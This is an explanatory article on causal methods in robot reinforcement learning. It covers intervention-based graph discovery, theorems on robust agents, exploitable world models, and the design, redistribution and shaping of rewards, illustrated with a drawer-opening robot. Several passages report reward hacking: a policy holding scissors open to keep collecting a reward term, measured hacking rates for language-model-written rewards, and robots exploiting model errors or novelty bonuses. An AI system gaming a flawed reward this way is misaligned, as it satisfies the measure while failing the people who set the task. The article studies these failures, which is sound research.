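If the middle drawer is the cause, it moves with probability 0.5 and takes the upper one with it 80% of the time, so both move in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of attempts. If the upper drawer is the cause, it moves with probability 0.4 and always takes the middle one with it, which also gives 40%. The other two counts match as well, provided the middle drawer moves on its own in a sixth of the remaining attempts. The arm can produce the same counts if 40% of its movements catch both drawers and 10% catch only the middle one. Recording more attempts of the same kind, even a million, wouldn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

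Now let the robot push the upper drawer, which starts partly open, and touch nothing else. If the middle drawer stays still, upper → middle is wrong, because under that graph the middle drawer moves whenever the upper one does. To separate the other two graphs, someone can tie a string to the middle handle and pull it with the arm out of the way:

| Graph | Push the upper drawer | Pull the middle drawer with a string |
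|---|---|---|
| middle → upper | Middle stays still | Upper moves in 80% of trials |
| upper → middle | Middle always moves | Upper stays still |
| middle ← arm → upper | Middle stays still | Upper stays still |

Whether the arm or a catch moves the upper drawer affects the specification. If the arm moves it, a penalty for moving the drawer can teach the robot to reach more carefully. If a catch moves it, the robot incurs the penalty on most successful attempts, however carefully it reaches.

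If the recordings leave out the arm's path, it is a confounder, a hidden common cause of both drawers' movements. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that with hidden confounders, passive data and interventions give different answers, and only interventions show an action's true effect. In the recordings, the upper drawer moves 80% of the time when the middle one does, but if the arm is the cause, pulling the middle drawer with a string never moves the upper one.

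The choice of variables also limits what a test can show. "Moves" covers sliding both in and out, so pushing the upper drawer inward wouldn't reveal a catch that works only when the drawer slides outward.

### Rewarding an agent for finding its mistakes

A robot can't try every possible intervention when its surroundings have many variables. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) trained an agent to find useful interventions by rewarding behaviour that could expose an error in its current causal graph. Their grid world contains food, keys, chests, and a button that switches a lamp on and off. The agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating. It uses up keys to open chests, which give the reward.

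In two of the three versions of this world, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so in its recordings, having a key appears to raise its health. To discover the mistake, it has to use up the key on a chest and then eat without a key.

Noise makes this mistake persistent. Food sometimes appears in cells that contain none, so seeing food is an imperfect guide to whether health will rise. Suppose that predictions based on food are wrong 10% of the time, while predictions based on the key are wrong only when the agent eats without one:

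| Meals eaten without a key | Error when relying on food | Error when relying on the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

An agent that nearly always eats with a key in hand gets better predictions from the wrong graph. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one whose predictions hold up best under the least favourable policy:

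```
G* = the graph G that minimizes [ the maximum over policies π of L_π(G) ]
```

L_π(G) is the graph's squared prediction error on data from policy π. In the table, the worst case is 10% for food and 100% for the key, so food is the better choice.

To approximate this graph, their program fits a linear model that predicts each variable's next value from the present values of all of them. A penalty on the weights pushes unneeded ones toward zero, and the program draws an arrow for each large weight that remains. It then writes a reward for an intervention, trains a policy on that reward, adds the new recordings to the data and fits the graph again. Volodin and colleagues compared three such rewards:

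| Method | What earns reward | Example with the drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | A high value of the supposed cause with a low value of its effect | Moving the upper drawer while the middle one stays still |
| Node | Bringing one variable to a chosen value and keeping the rest as before | Holding the upper drawer 50 mm open |
| Loss | Large errors in the current graph's predictions | Doing whatever the graph predicts worst |

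Random actions were enough to find the correct graph when items were placed at random in a small grid. On a fixed map where the agent had to collect the key before the food, agents without interventions hardly ever found the correct graph. On a larger map with the food near the key and the chest far away, they never did. Interventions led to the correct graph more often on both maps. The loss method worked best on the fixed map, because the other two methods had to pick the right arrow or variable to test. Those two methods also stopped finding good policies as the number of variables grew.

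These results come from ten runs per setting in a very simple world. Volodin and colleagues wrote the program that turned each observation into variables, and they added combinations such as "food and a key" so that a linear model would be enough. A robot with a camera would first have to extract the drawers from the image. The researchers measured whether the agent found the right graph, but not whether it then performed its task better.

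Hidden states cause a deeper problem, because there may be no single best graph. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which two states look identical but lead to different outcomes. The best prediction depends on how often the policy enters each state, so two policies can produce different graphs even with unlimited data.

On a real robot, the loss method would also need limits, because knocking over the cabinet produces large prediction errors and so would earn a high reward.

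### Intervening in simulation

A robot can make repeated mistakes in simulation without damaging real objects. The thesis *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (Lee, 2024) uses a simulator to determine which variables a robot needs. Lee calls this approach structural sim-to-real transfer. The CREST method selects the inputs for a control policy, and SCALE selects them for a reusable skill.

For the drawer, such a method could start from a motion that opens the simulated drawer, then change one variable at a time and repeat the motion. The policy needs the handle's height if raising the handle by 50 mm makes the gripper miss, but it can do without the cabinet's colour if repainting the cabinet changes nothing. An engineer then trains a policy on the selected variables and transfers it to the real robot. A policy that never receives the colour can't learn to depend on it, which is why Lee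 describes these policies as robust to irrelevant changes "by construction".

This robustness depends on selecting the right variables. If damp air makes the real drawer stick but the simulator doesn't model this, humidity will seem irrelevant. Selecting variables by whether they affect the motion can also discard ones the person cares about. The upper drawer's position may make no difference to opening the middle one, so a policy trained this way might not receive that position as input and couldn't learn to leave the upper drawer as it was.

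### How many arrows to expect

Many methods for learning causal models assume that the causal graph is sparse, meaning that each variable depends directly on only a few others. A robot that has fewer possible dependencies to consider should need less data and pick up fewer accidental correlations. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the sparsity assumption by analysing eight simulated tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a widely used collection of robot-control benchmarks.

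They didn't have to estimate the graph from recordings, because the simulator's equations can be differentiated. For each pair of variables, they computed how much a tiny change in one would alter the other at the next time step. If that derivative is zero in every possible state, there is no arrow. They calculated these derivatives along a million steps of each task:

| Task | Possible arrows between state variables | Share always absent |
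|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 16 | 0% |
| Spin an object with a finger | 36 | 0% |
| Turn an object with a finger | 36 | 0% |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 64 | 0% |
| Run on two legs | 324 | 5.25% |
| Run like a cheetah | 324 | 5.25% |
| Swim with a jointed body | 256 | 11.7% |
| Reach a target with an arm | 16 | 18.75% |

The true shares could be even lower, because a derivative that was zero throughout the recordings might not be zero elsewhere. Every motor command affected every state variable at some point.

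Many arrows in the causal graph disappeared temporarily. When the finger let go of the object it was spinning, the two stopped affecting each other, and when the ball's string went slack, the cup no longer pulled on the ball. Similarly, there should be an arrow from gripper to drawer only while they are in contact. A single fixed graph would have to include that arrow all the time, but a model that switches between graphs could drop it whenever the gripper lets go.

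Pandaram and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict the next state, but it didn't discover this pattern. Its derivatives were zero far less often than the simulator's. Penalizing all the derivatives produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. Penalizing only those that should have been zero avoided this problem, but required using the simulator to identify them.

The recordings came only from trained policies, and most of the tasks involve a single connected body, whose joints affect one another. The causal graph for a kitchen full of separate objects may well be sparser. But an algorithm that assumes sparsity could delete real dependencies, especially those that appear only during contact.

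### What robust behaviour implies

A robot might also acquire a causal model without anyone setting out to teach it one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes. Their main conditions are:

- The agent's regret stays below a small number δ after every local intervention, and after random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing the humidity or shifting an object by 10 cm.
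- The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise afterwards.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single decision rule is always best.
- The decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its payoff. Predicting whether a drawer will stick meets this condition, but pulling the drawer doesn't.

Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose a system earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a drawer is jammed, and we want to find the probability θ of a jam that its decisions imply. We tell it that someone has jammed the drawer with probability q and otherwise left it alone. The probability of a jam is now

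```
q + (1 − q)θ
```

The best prediction changes from "free" to "jammed" when the probability of a jam reaches 0.5. If the system switches at q = 0.375, then θ must be 0.2. We can repeat the questions after telling the system that the air is damp. If it now switches at q = 0.167, θ has risen to 0.4, so humidity affects jamming. We can fill in the graph by repeating this for other variables.

A system with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, a switch at 0.375 is consistent with any θ from 0.16 to 0.24. Richens and Everitt proved that, for small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and that weak arrows may be missed. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones where a variable has no effect on the expected payoff. They also proved the reverse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find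 low-regret decisions.

The last condition on the list excludes most of what robots do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that condition, extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant.

A related theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can complete sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

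```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. The theorem requires an agent that observes the full state. It also doesn't determine which of two variables causes the other when both change in the same time step, so we couldn't use it to find out which drawer was dragging the other.

These results apply only to agents that meet the conditions, and today's robots often don't. With a rigid gripper, the simulation-trained policy that Hughes tested usually failed to lift its object when the table was 6 mm higher than expected, so its regret under that small change was large.

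### Finding the variable a person cares about

A designer who wanted to base the reward on a capable robot's internal representation of the drawer's position couldn't use Richens and Everitt's theorem to locate it. Their procedure uses only the agent's decisions, so it would recover the same graph from two networks that made the same decisions, even if one stored the drawer's position in a single unit and the other spread it over thousands.

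A forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the procedure recovers. The person asking the questions chooses the variables, so the same agent could yield one graph about sodium intake and blood pressure and another about diet and life expectancy. Neither graph has to match how the agent represents health. To recover a graph that includes the variable "the middle drawer is open", someone must already be able to define it and tell the agent when it has changed.

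Real robots usually have to notice changes for themselves. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that aren't told their task or situation, so their knowledge of it must be in their memory of past observations. Richens and Everitt answer a similar concern by arguing that adapting to an unannounced change is at least as hard as adapting to an announced one, so it requires at least as much causal knowledge. This argument supports their claim about what the agent knows, but it doesn't help a designer find that knowledge inside the agent.

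The theorem also covers only variables that affect the agent's payoff. A robot rewarded by a distance sensor behind the middle drawer could meet every condition without modelling the upper drawer, provided the upper drawer doesn't affect the sensor. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that have low regret only on average or can't observe the full state. It also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states when none of its goals depend on the difference. A causal model learned through a flawed reward may therefore lack the variable needed to correct that reward.

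Nayebi also proved that knowing the probability of every outcome of every action isn't generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, the success rates of short and long pulls don't show whether a long pull would have worked in a particular attempt where a short one failed.

### Planning with an imperfect model

A robot with a model of its surroundings can practise in the model before moving, but it may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that a fast pull opens the drawer 90% of the time and a careful pull 85%, but on the real cabinet the fast pull works only 70% of the time. A robot trained in the model will choose the fast pull, even if the reward is correct.

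*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if one ranks some policy above another and the other model ranks them the opposite way. The paper proves that this happens whenever three conditions hold:

- The two models don't rank all policies identically.
- Neither model gives every policy the same score.
- The available policies include every small adjustment to the action probabilities of at least one policy.

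The last condition holds for most kinds of learned policy. Restricting the robot to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent reversals either. But the theorem proves only that a reversal exists, and that reversal could be too small to matter.

The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let the reward at each step be between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest disagreement the designer will tolerate, so that the two models never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders by more than ε each. Let δ now stand for the model's largest error in predicting the next state. If a pull really slips 10% of the time and the model predicts 9%, for example, the error for that pull is 0.01. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the discount γ lets the robot look. Large reversals are impossible if this horizon is no longer than

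```
H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]
```

With ε = 1, this gives:

| Largest prediction error, δ | Safe horizon, H | Highest safe discount, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.5 steps | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives a slightly shorter horizon and makes it easier to see that planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about 100 times as accurate. The formula applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions, whereas a drawer's position and a motor's force vary continuously. It also uses the model's largest error anywhere, so a single badly modelled contact can shorten the guaranteed horizon even if the robot rarely makes that contact.

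Shortening the horizon also reduces the value of distant rewards. At a discount of 0.91, a reward of 1 for opening the drawer after 40 steps is worth only about 0.02 at the start, so without a dense reward the robot gains little by starting a long task.

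## Building a reward from a causal model

Suppose an engineer has a causal model of the cabinet and a reward function that mistakenly rewards the robot for opening the upper drawer. The model might help the engineer notice the mistake and take the upper drawer out of the reward, which would bring the reward closer to the intended task. It might instead help the robot work out more quickly which movements earn the reward, but the reward would still be wrong, and the robot would learn to open the wrong drawer sooner.

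Researchers have used causal models to choose what a reward may depend on, to shape it with extra guidance, and to assign credit for a delayed reward to the actions that led to it. Two methods from earlier sections limit what the reward depends on. Re-rendering the video frames stopped the upper drawer from affecting Robometer's score, and ReCouPLe used people's reasons to make a reward model ignore colour. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang et al., June 2026) does something similar for rewards that a language model writes as code.

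### Reward terms that only sound right

A language model tends to pick reward terms whose names fit the task. In one simulated task, two robot hands have to grasp a pot by its handles and lift it. The language model added a seemingly reasonable term for the pot's upward speed, but that speed changes abruptly whenever the hands make or lose contact with the pot. The resulting signal was so noisy that the policy never learned the task.

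In the scissors task mentioned earlier, the policy learned from the added term to hold the scissors slightly open and keep collecting the reward.

Yang and colleagues found that, across 20 two-handed tasks, 21.2% of the rewards Eureka generated gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% led to reward hacking. For URDP, a later system that adds a statistical search over the weights, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. Both systems restart their search for each new task, whereas the Causal Reward World Model is meant to learn once, from many tasks, which reward terms are worth including.

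### Changing the weights

The researchers first ran Eureka and URDP on 14 tasks, producing about 140 reward functions with three to eight terms each. For every function, they trained a policy with each of 30 sets of weights and recorded how well it did on the task's own success measure. Each change of weights is an intervention, so the results can show how a term affects success.

Six of these training runs show how this works:

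| Weight on hold distance | Weight on grasp force | Weight on object rotation | Weight on object position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.331 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.382 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the weight on grasp force, and raising it more than doubled the score. The first and third differ only in the weight on hold distance, which barely affected the score. In the last three rows, increasing the weight on object position raised the score at first and then lowered it. The second row is harder to use because two weights changed at once. Each row is a single training run, and results vary between runs, so the method relies on patterns across many runs.

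To combine the tasks, the researchers gave equivalent quantities the same name. For instance, the positions of the scissors and the pot both became "object position".

### The coarse graph and its refinement

LimiX, a network pretrained to estimate causal relationships from tables of data, turned these results into a first graph. It assigns a strength to every possible arrow, and dividing each strength by the largest gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

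This graph contains mistakes, partly because LimiX receives only the weights and final scores. In a task where one hand throws a ball to the other, the graph included the ball's velocity, which was irrelevant. It also left out an arrow involving the penalty for hard impacts, which matters only while the ball touches a hand.

The researchers therefore refined the graph with step-by-step recordings of the physical quantities behind the reward terms. They gave each arrow a lasting strength and let a small neural network adjust it from moment to moment:

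```
strength now = lasting strength × (1 + adjustment for the present state)
```

Suppose the arrow from grasp force to object position has a lasting strength of 0.5. An adjustment of −1 when the hand isn't touching the object reduces the strength to 0, and an adjustment of +0.4 during firm contact raises it to 0.7. If the lasting strength were 0, the strength would stay at 0 whatever the adjustment. The adjustments let the network account for brief contacts without adding a permanent arrow for each one.

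Training chooses the lasting strengths and the adjustments so as to keep three quantities small:

- the error in predicting each quantity's next value from the present ones
- a penalty for loops, because the finished graph must not contain any
- a penalty for departing from the coarse graph, equal to the square of confidence × change, summed over the arrows

Removing an arrow of strength 1 adds 1 to the last penalty if the confidence in it was 1, but only 0.04 if the confidence was 0.2. Removing a low-confidence arrow therefore takes much less evidence from the recordings than removing a high-confidence one.

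The finished graph mixes arrows for physical effects with arrows for training effects. An arrow from grasp force to object position means that squeezing the object affects where it goes. An arrow from grasp force to the score means that putting more weight on grasp force in the reward produces a policy that succeeds more often. The step-by-step recordings contain the physical quantities but not the final score, so evidence for arrows into the score must come from the weight experiments. A path that includes both kinds of arrow doesn't strictly predict what will happen if someone adds its first quantity to a reward. Yang and colleagues don't claim to recover the full physics, and they treat the graph as guidance for the language model.

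### Pruning the code

A program then divides the arrows into a strong and a weak group, and discards any whose strength is below the midpoint between the groups' averages. It lists the cause, effect and strength of each remaining arrow, and gives this list to the language model together with a description of a new task and the quantities the robot can observe.

The prompt tells the language model to use only terms with a path to the score, to set the coefficient of any other term to 0, and to use the strengths as a guide to the remaining coefficients. For the drawer, the result might be:

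```
reward = 1.0 × opening of the middle drawer
       + 0.6 × grip on the handle
       + 0.0 × speed of the arm
```

A term that reliably ruins training also has a strong causal effect on the score. The program selects arrows by their absolute strength, and the prompt describes strengths as ranging from 0 to 1, so it is unclear how the language model should tell a harmful term from a helpful one.

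### Results on six new tasks

Yang and colleagues built the graph from 14 of the 20 tasks and tested it on the other six. The language model wrote 16 candidate rewards for each task and never revised them. The success rate was .92 for throwing two objects from hand to hand at once and .87 for lifting the pot, and it averaged .85 over the six tasks.

Eureka needed four rounds of revision on these tasks and URDP needed one to four, with each round taking about an hour on eight graphics processors. The rewards written with the graph needed no revision, and they did better than Eureka's on the two tasks above and about as well as URDP's. Someone still has to train policies on the 16 candidate rewards to find out how well they work.

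The language model did much worse without the graph, with almost no success on lifting the pot or pouring from a kettle. When the researchers instead asked it to guess the causal graph from the task description and then prune its reward in the same way, average success fell from .85 to .09. Asking the model to reason about causes was therefore not enough, and most of the benefit came from the experiments used to build the graph.

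Those experiments took 4,200 training runs, or roughly 50 hours on the same eight processors. Eureka's revision takes four hours per task, so the graph starts to save time at about the thirteenth new task. That estimate leaves out the time needed to produce the original 140 reward functions.

The researchers also took a graph built from all 20 tasks and tested it on three tasks that used a single robot arm and a different physics simulator. Success was .64 on picking up a cube, .80 on turning a tap and .89 on opening a cabinet. Some of the graph's content therefore carries over to other robots, at least when the new task involves quantities already in the graph.

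### What the success measure leaves out

The graph shows which reward terms affect a score that a person has already defined. Suppose the score for the drawer task is the 54 mm rule, and a candidate term penalizes movement of the upper drawer. If changing the penalty's weight doesn't affect how often the middle drawer opens, the graph will contain no path from the penalty to the score. The language model will then prune the penalty by setting its coefficient to 0, which removes the only term that protected the upper drawer.

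So the method can make a reward match the success measure more closely, as it did for the scissors, where the measure was right and the added term was wrong. If the measure leaves out something the designer wants, the method can't correct the reward for that omission.

People also have to name the variables in advance. The graph covers common quantities such as position, contact and orientation. Yang and colleagues say that it can't account for variables that were left out, such as the flow of a liquid or the constraints on a soft object. Adding a variable requires collecting more training data.

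The evidence from real robots is limited to scoring recordings. For each of three tasks, a person steered a robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts, which makes 625 pairs of a success and a failure. The table shows how often the generated reward gave the success a higher average score:

| Task | Reward written without the graph | Reward written with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
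| Lift a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Open scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |

No robot trained on these rewards outside simulation. Robometer also ranked most successes above most failures before training showed that it confused different drawers. The failures a person demonstrates may be quite unlike the ones a policy would find. The result is good evidence that the rewards work on real measurements, but weaker evidence that they would still work when a policy is trained to maximize them.

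### Finding the causes of a reward

A causal model can also start from a reward that already exists and identify what it depends on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to decide which variables a policy should receive. A network predicts the reward r from all the variables and then again with one variable, j, hidden. The value of knowing j is the average of

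```
log [ p(r | all variables) / p(r | all variables except j) ]
```

where p is the probability that the network gives to the reward that actually occurred. If hiding the drawer's position lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, that step contributes log 1.5, or 0.41. If hiding the cabinet's colour changes nothing, it contributes 0. The variables whose average exceeds a threshold count as the reward's direct causes, or causal parents.

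The method then adds everything that influences those parents through the physics. If the reward depends on the middle drawer and the gripper moves the drawer, the policy also needs the gripper's position. An earlier method kept every variable that the robot could affect, which would include all the other drawers. It could also leave out variables that matter, such as the state of a traffic light, which a car can't change but has to obey.

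Wang and colleagues tested their variable selection on simulated block-moving tasks with 40 added distractor variables. When they replaced every irrelevant variable with random noise, policies trained on their selection or on a correct selection made by hand kept about the same success rate. Policies that used the earlier method's selection or all the variables did not maintain their success rates. The method must start from a list of separate variables, and the researchers leave extending it to images for future work.

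This kind of selection doesn't correct the reward. In the February talk *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) presents this line of work as a remedy for slow learning and poor generalization. If a reward for opening the middle drawer responds to the upper one, an accurate analysis will list the upper drawer as a cause, and the policy will receive its position. An engineer could still use the list to check the reward, because finding the upper drawer there would reveal the fault.

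### Crediting the right moment

When a robot receives one reward at the end of a long attempt, it has to work out which steps earned it. Reward redistribution replaces the final reward with smaller rewards at the steps that seem responsible. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every step has a hidden reward, which depends on only some parts of the state and action, and that the return R is the discounted sum of these rewards. They train a network to choose estimates r̂ that minimize

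```
( R − [ r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + … ] )²
```

over many attempts, while learning which variables the hidden reward depends on.

When γ = 1, the value of single steps can be calculated from the totals for whole attempts. Suppose an attempt with two steps of reaching and three of pulling returns 6, and another with five steps of reaching and one of pulling returns 2. The only values per step that fit both totals are 0 for reaching and 2 for pulling. The robot can then learn from each pull as it happens.

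On a simulated running robot that received its reward only at the end of an attempt, this method reached a return of about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best earlier method. The method did worse when the learned graph had too many or too few arrows. On a swimming robot, the average return was 262 with a moderate penalty on the number of arrows, 159 with no penalty and 158 with a penalty ten times as large, although the results varied a lot between runs. Zhang and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the reward function never changes.

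Moving a reward to an earlier step doesn't change which task it rewards. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduced a widely used form of redistribution, proves that the best policies stay the same. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) traces an outcome back through a graph of explanations, and also changes the timing of the reward but not its total. If the final reward was for opening the upper drawer, these methods credit the pull that opened it.

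### Crediting the right part of the robot

Credit can also go to the wrong part of the body. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2023) considers a wheeled robot that must carry a jug to a table. The robot's reward sums terms for reaching the table, keeping the jug upright, looking at the goal and avoiding collisions. Suppose that in one step the base steers well around a chair, which is worth 1 more than expected, while the arm tilts the jug, which is worth 3 less. An ordinary policy gradient applies the total of −2 to every motor, so it also discourages the good steering.

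Their method first has the robot move at random, then uses a hide-one-input test, like the one for finding a reward's causes, to learn which motors affect which reward terms. In training, each motor learns only from the terms it affects, so the base gets +1 and the arm gets −3. Random movement matters because if the base and arm always moved together, the test couldn't separate their effects. The effects also have to appear within a few steps, so the method suits dense rewards better than sparse ones.

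The resulting policies transferred from simulation to a real robot without further training and outperformed a strong motion planner there. The method doesn't change the sum of the reward terms, so its benefit is more efficient learning. It won't add a term that the designer left out, such as one for spilling.

### Shaping from recordings with a hidden cause

Potential-based shaping works best when the potential, Φ, is close to the highest return the robot can still earn from each state. Estimates of this return from recordings of people or other robots can be wrong if the demonstrators noticed things the learning robot can't. For example, an operator who can feel when a drawer is starting to stick might pull hard only when it slides freely. The recordings would then make hard pulls look safer than they are.

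Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, give an example with a robot walking down a hallway. The right step size depends on a factor that the demonstrators could sense and the robot can't. The table compares estimates of the return from an unstable and a stable posture:

| Source of the estimate | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
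|---|---|---|---|
| True values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Recordings of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Recordings of an unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal upper bound | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

An ordinary analysis of the unskilled demonstrator's recordings would penalize the robot heavily for regaining its balance. The causal method instead calculates the highest value that the recordings allow. Suppose the operator pulled hard in 80% of recordings and 70% of those pulls worked. The recordings don't show how a hard pull would have gone in the other 20%, so the method assumes it would always have worked, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. For longer tasks, it repeats this calculation backward from the last step. If several sets of recordings cover the same state, it uses the lowest of their upper bounds.

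Both estimates in the bottom row are too high, but the difference between them is right, and the bonus depends on that difference. In simulated grid worlds with hidden wind, robots that used these bounds learned the best route faster than robots that used ordinary estimates. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping means that even the bonus of −19 would only have slowed learning, without changing which policy is best. Li and colleagues say that their method is only meant to speed up training.

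Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used several approximations to adapt the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. They hid one or more sensor readings from the learner in 18 settings. Scores were scaled so that training without shaping scored 1. Causal shaping averaged 1.29, while two kinds of shaping that ignored the hidden readings averaged 0.85 and 0.96. A policy with a memory of past observations averaged 1.93, mostly because of very large gains in a few settings. Its median score was 0.89, compared with 1.09 for causal shaping.

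### Rewarding new interactions

Exploration bonuses reward a robot for trying unfamiliar things, which helps when the task reward is sparse. Wang describes one called ELDEN, which uses a causal model to predict which objects are affecting one another at each moment. The robot earns a bonus for causing interactions that the model predicts with low certainty. Touching a drawer handle for the first time would earn a larger bonus than waving the arm in a new pattern. Robots learned faster with ELDEN than with earlier exploration bonuses or none.

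Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus does not cancel out over an attempt. A robot that has learned to open the middle drawer can still earn more by bumping the upper one, as long as the model's predictions of what will happen are uncertain. The bonus should fade as the model improves, but until then it rewards the robot for disturbing objects its owner may want left alone.
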